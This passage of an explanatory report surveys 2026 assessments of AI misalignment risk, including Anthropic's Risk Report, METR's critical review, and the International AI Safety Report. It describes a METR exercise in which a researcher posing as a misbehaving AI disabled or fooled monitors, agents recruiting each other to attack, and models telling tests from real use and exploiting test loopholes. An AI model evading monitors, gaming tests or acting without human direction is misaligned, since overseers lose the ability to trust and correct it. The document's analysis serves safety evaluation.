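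How much protection a hundredfold reduction gives depends on the number of agents. If each of 1,200 agents had a 5% chance of attacking something, we would expect about 60 attacks. Cutting that chance to 0.05% would lower the expected number to 0.6, but would still leave about a 45% chance of at least one attack. This calculation assumes that the agents act independently, but these agents were recruiting each other.

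### How much reassurance outsiders found

In an August assessment of its own models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway.

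METR's reviewers agreed with the rating but not with much of the reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say their best guess is that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and only secondarily because of safeguards or good training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they are not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

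The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither. The review is therefore best read as an informed judgement about the company's argument, not an independent test of its models.

Earlier in the year, METR had tested the monitoring itself by having one of its researchers work inside Anthropic for several weeks and play the part of a misbehaving AI (METR, 2026). The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once, so METR thinks current models would find it very hard to do the same. This protection depends on models continuing to do their planning where people can read it.

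If limited ability is the main source of safety, then safety will shrink as models improve unless alignment and monitoring improve too. evhub (2025) takes a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for colleagues at Anthropic, considering most current language models pretty well aligned but still being very worried about future ones. Cotra adds that there is no settled way to measure whether a more powerful system would try to undermine human control.

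The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, is the closest thing to a common view among experts. It found that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so testing before release has become less reliable.

The experts judged in February, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. In August OpenAI wrote that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the experts meant a situation with no clear way to regain control, while OpenAI was describing agents that did things no human had directed but that people were able to stop.
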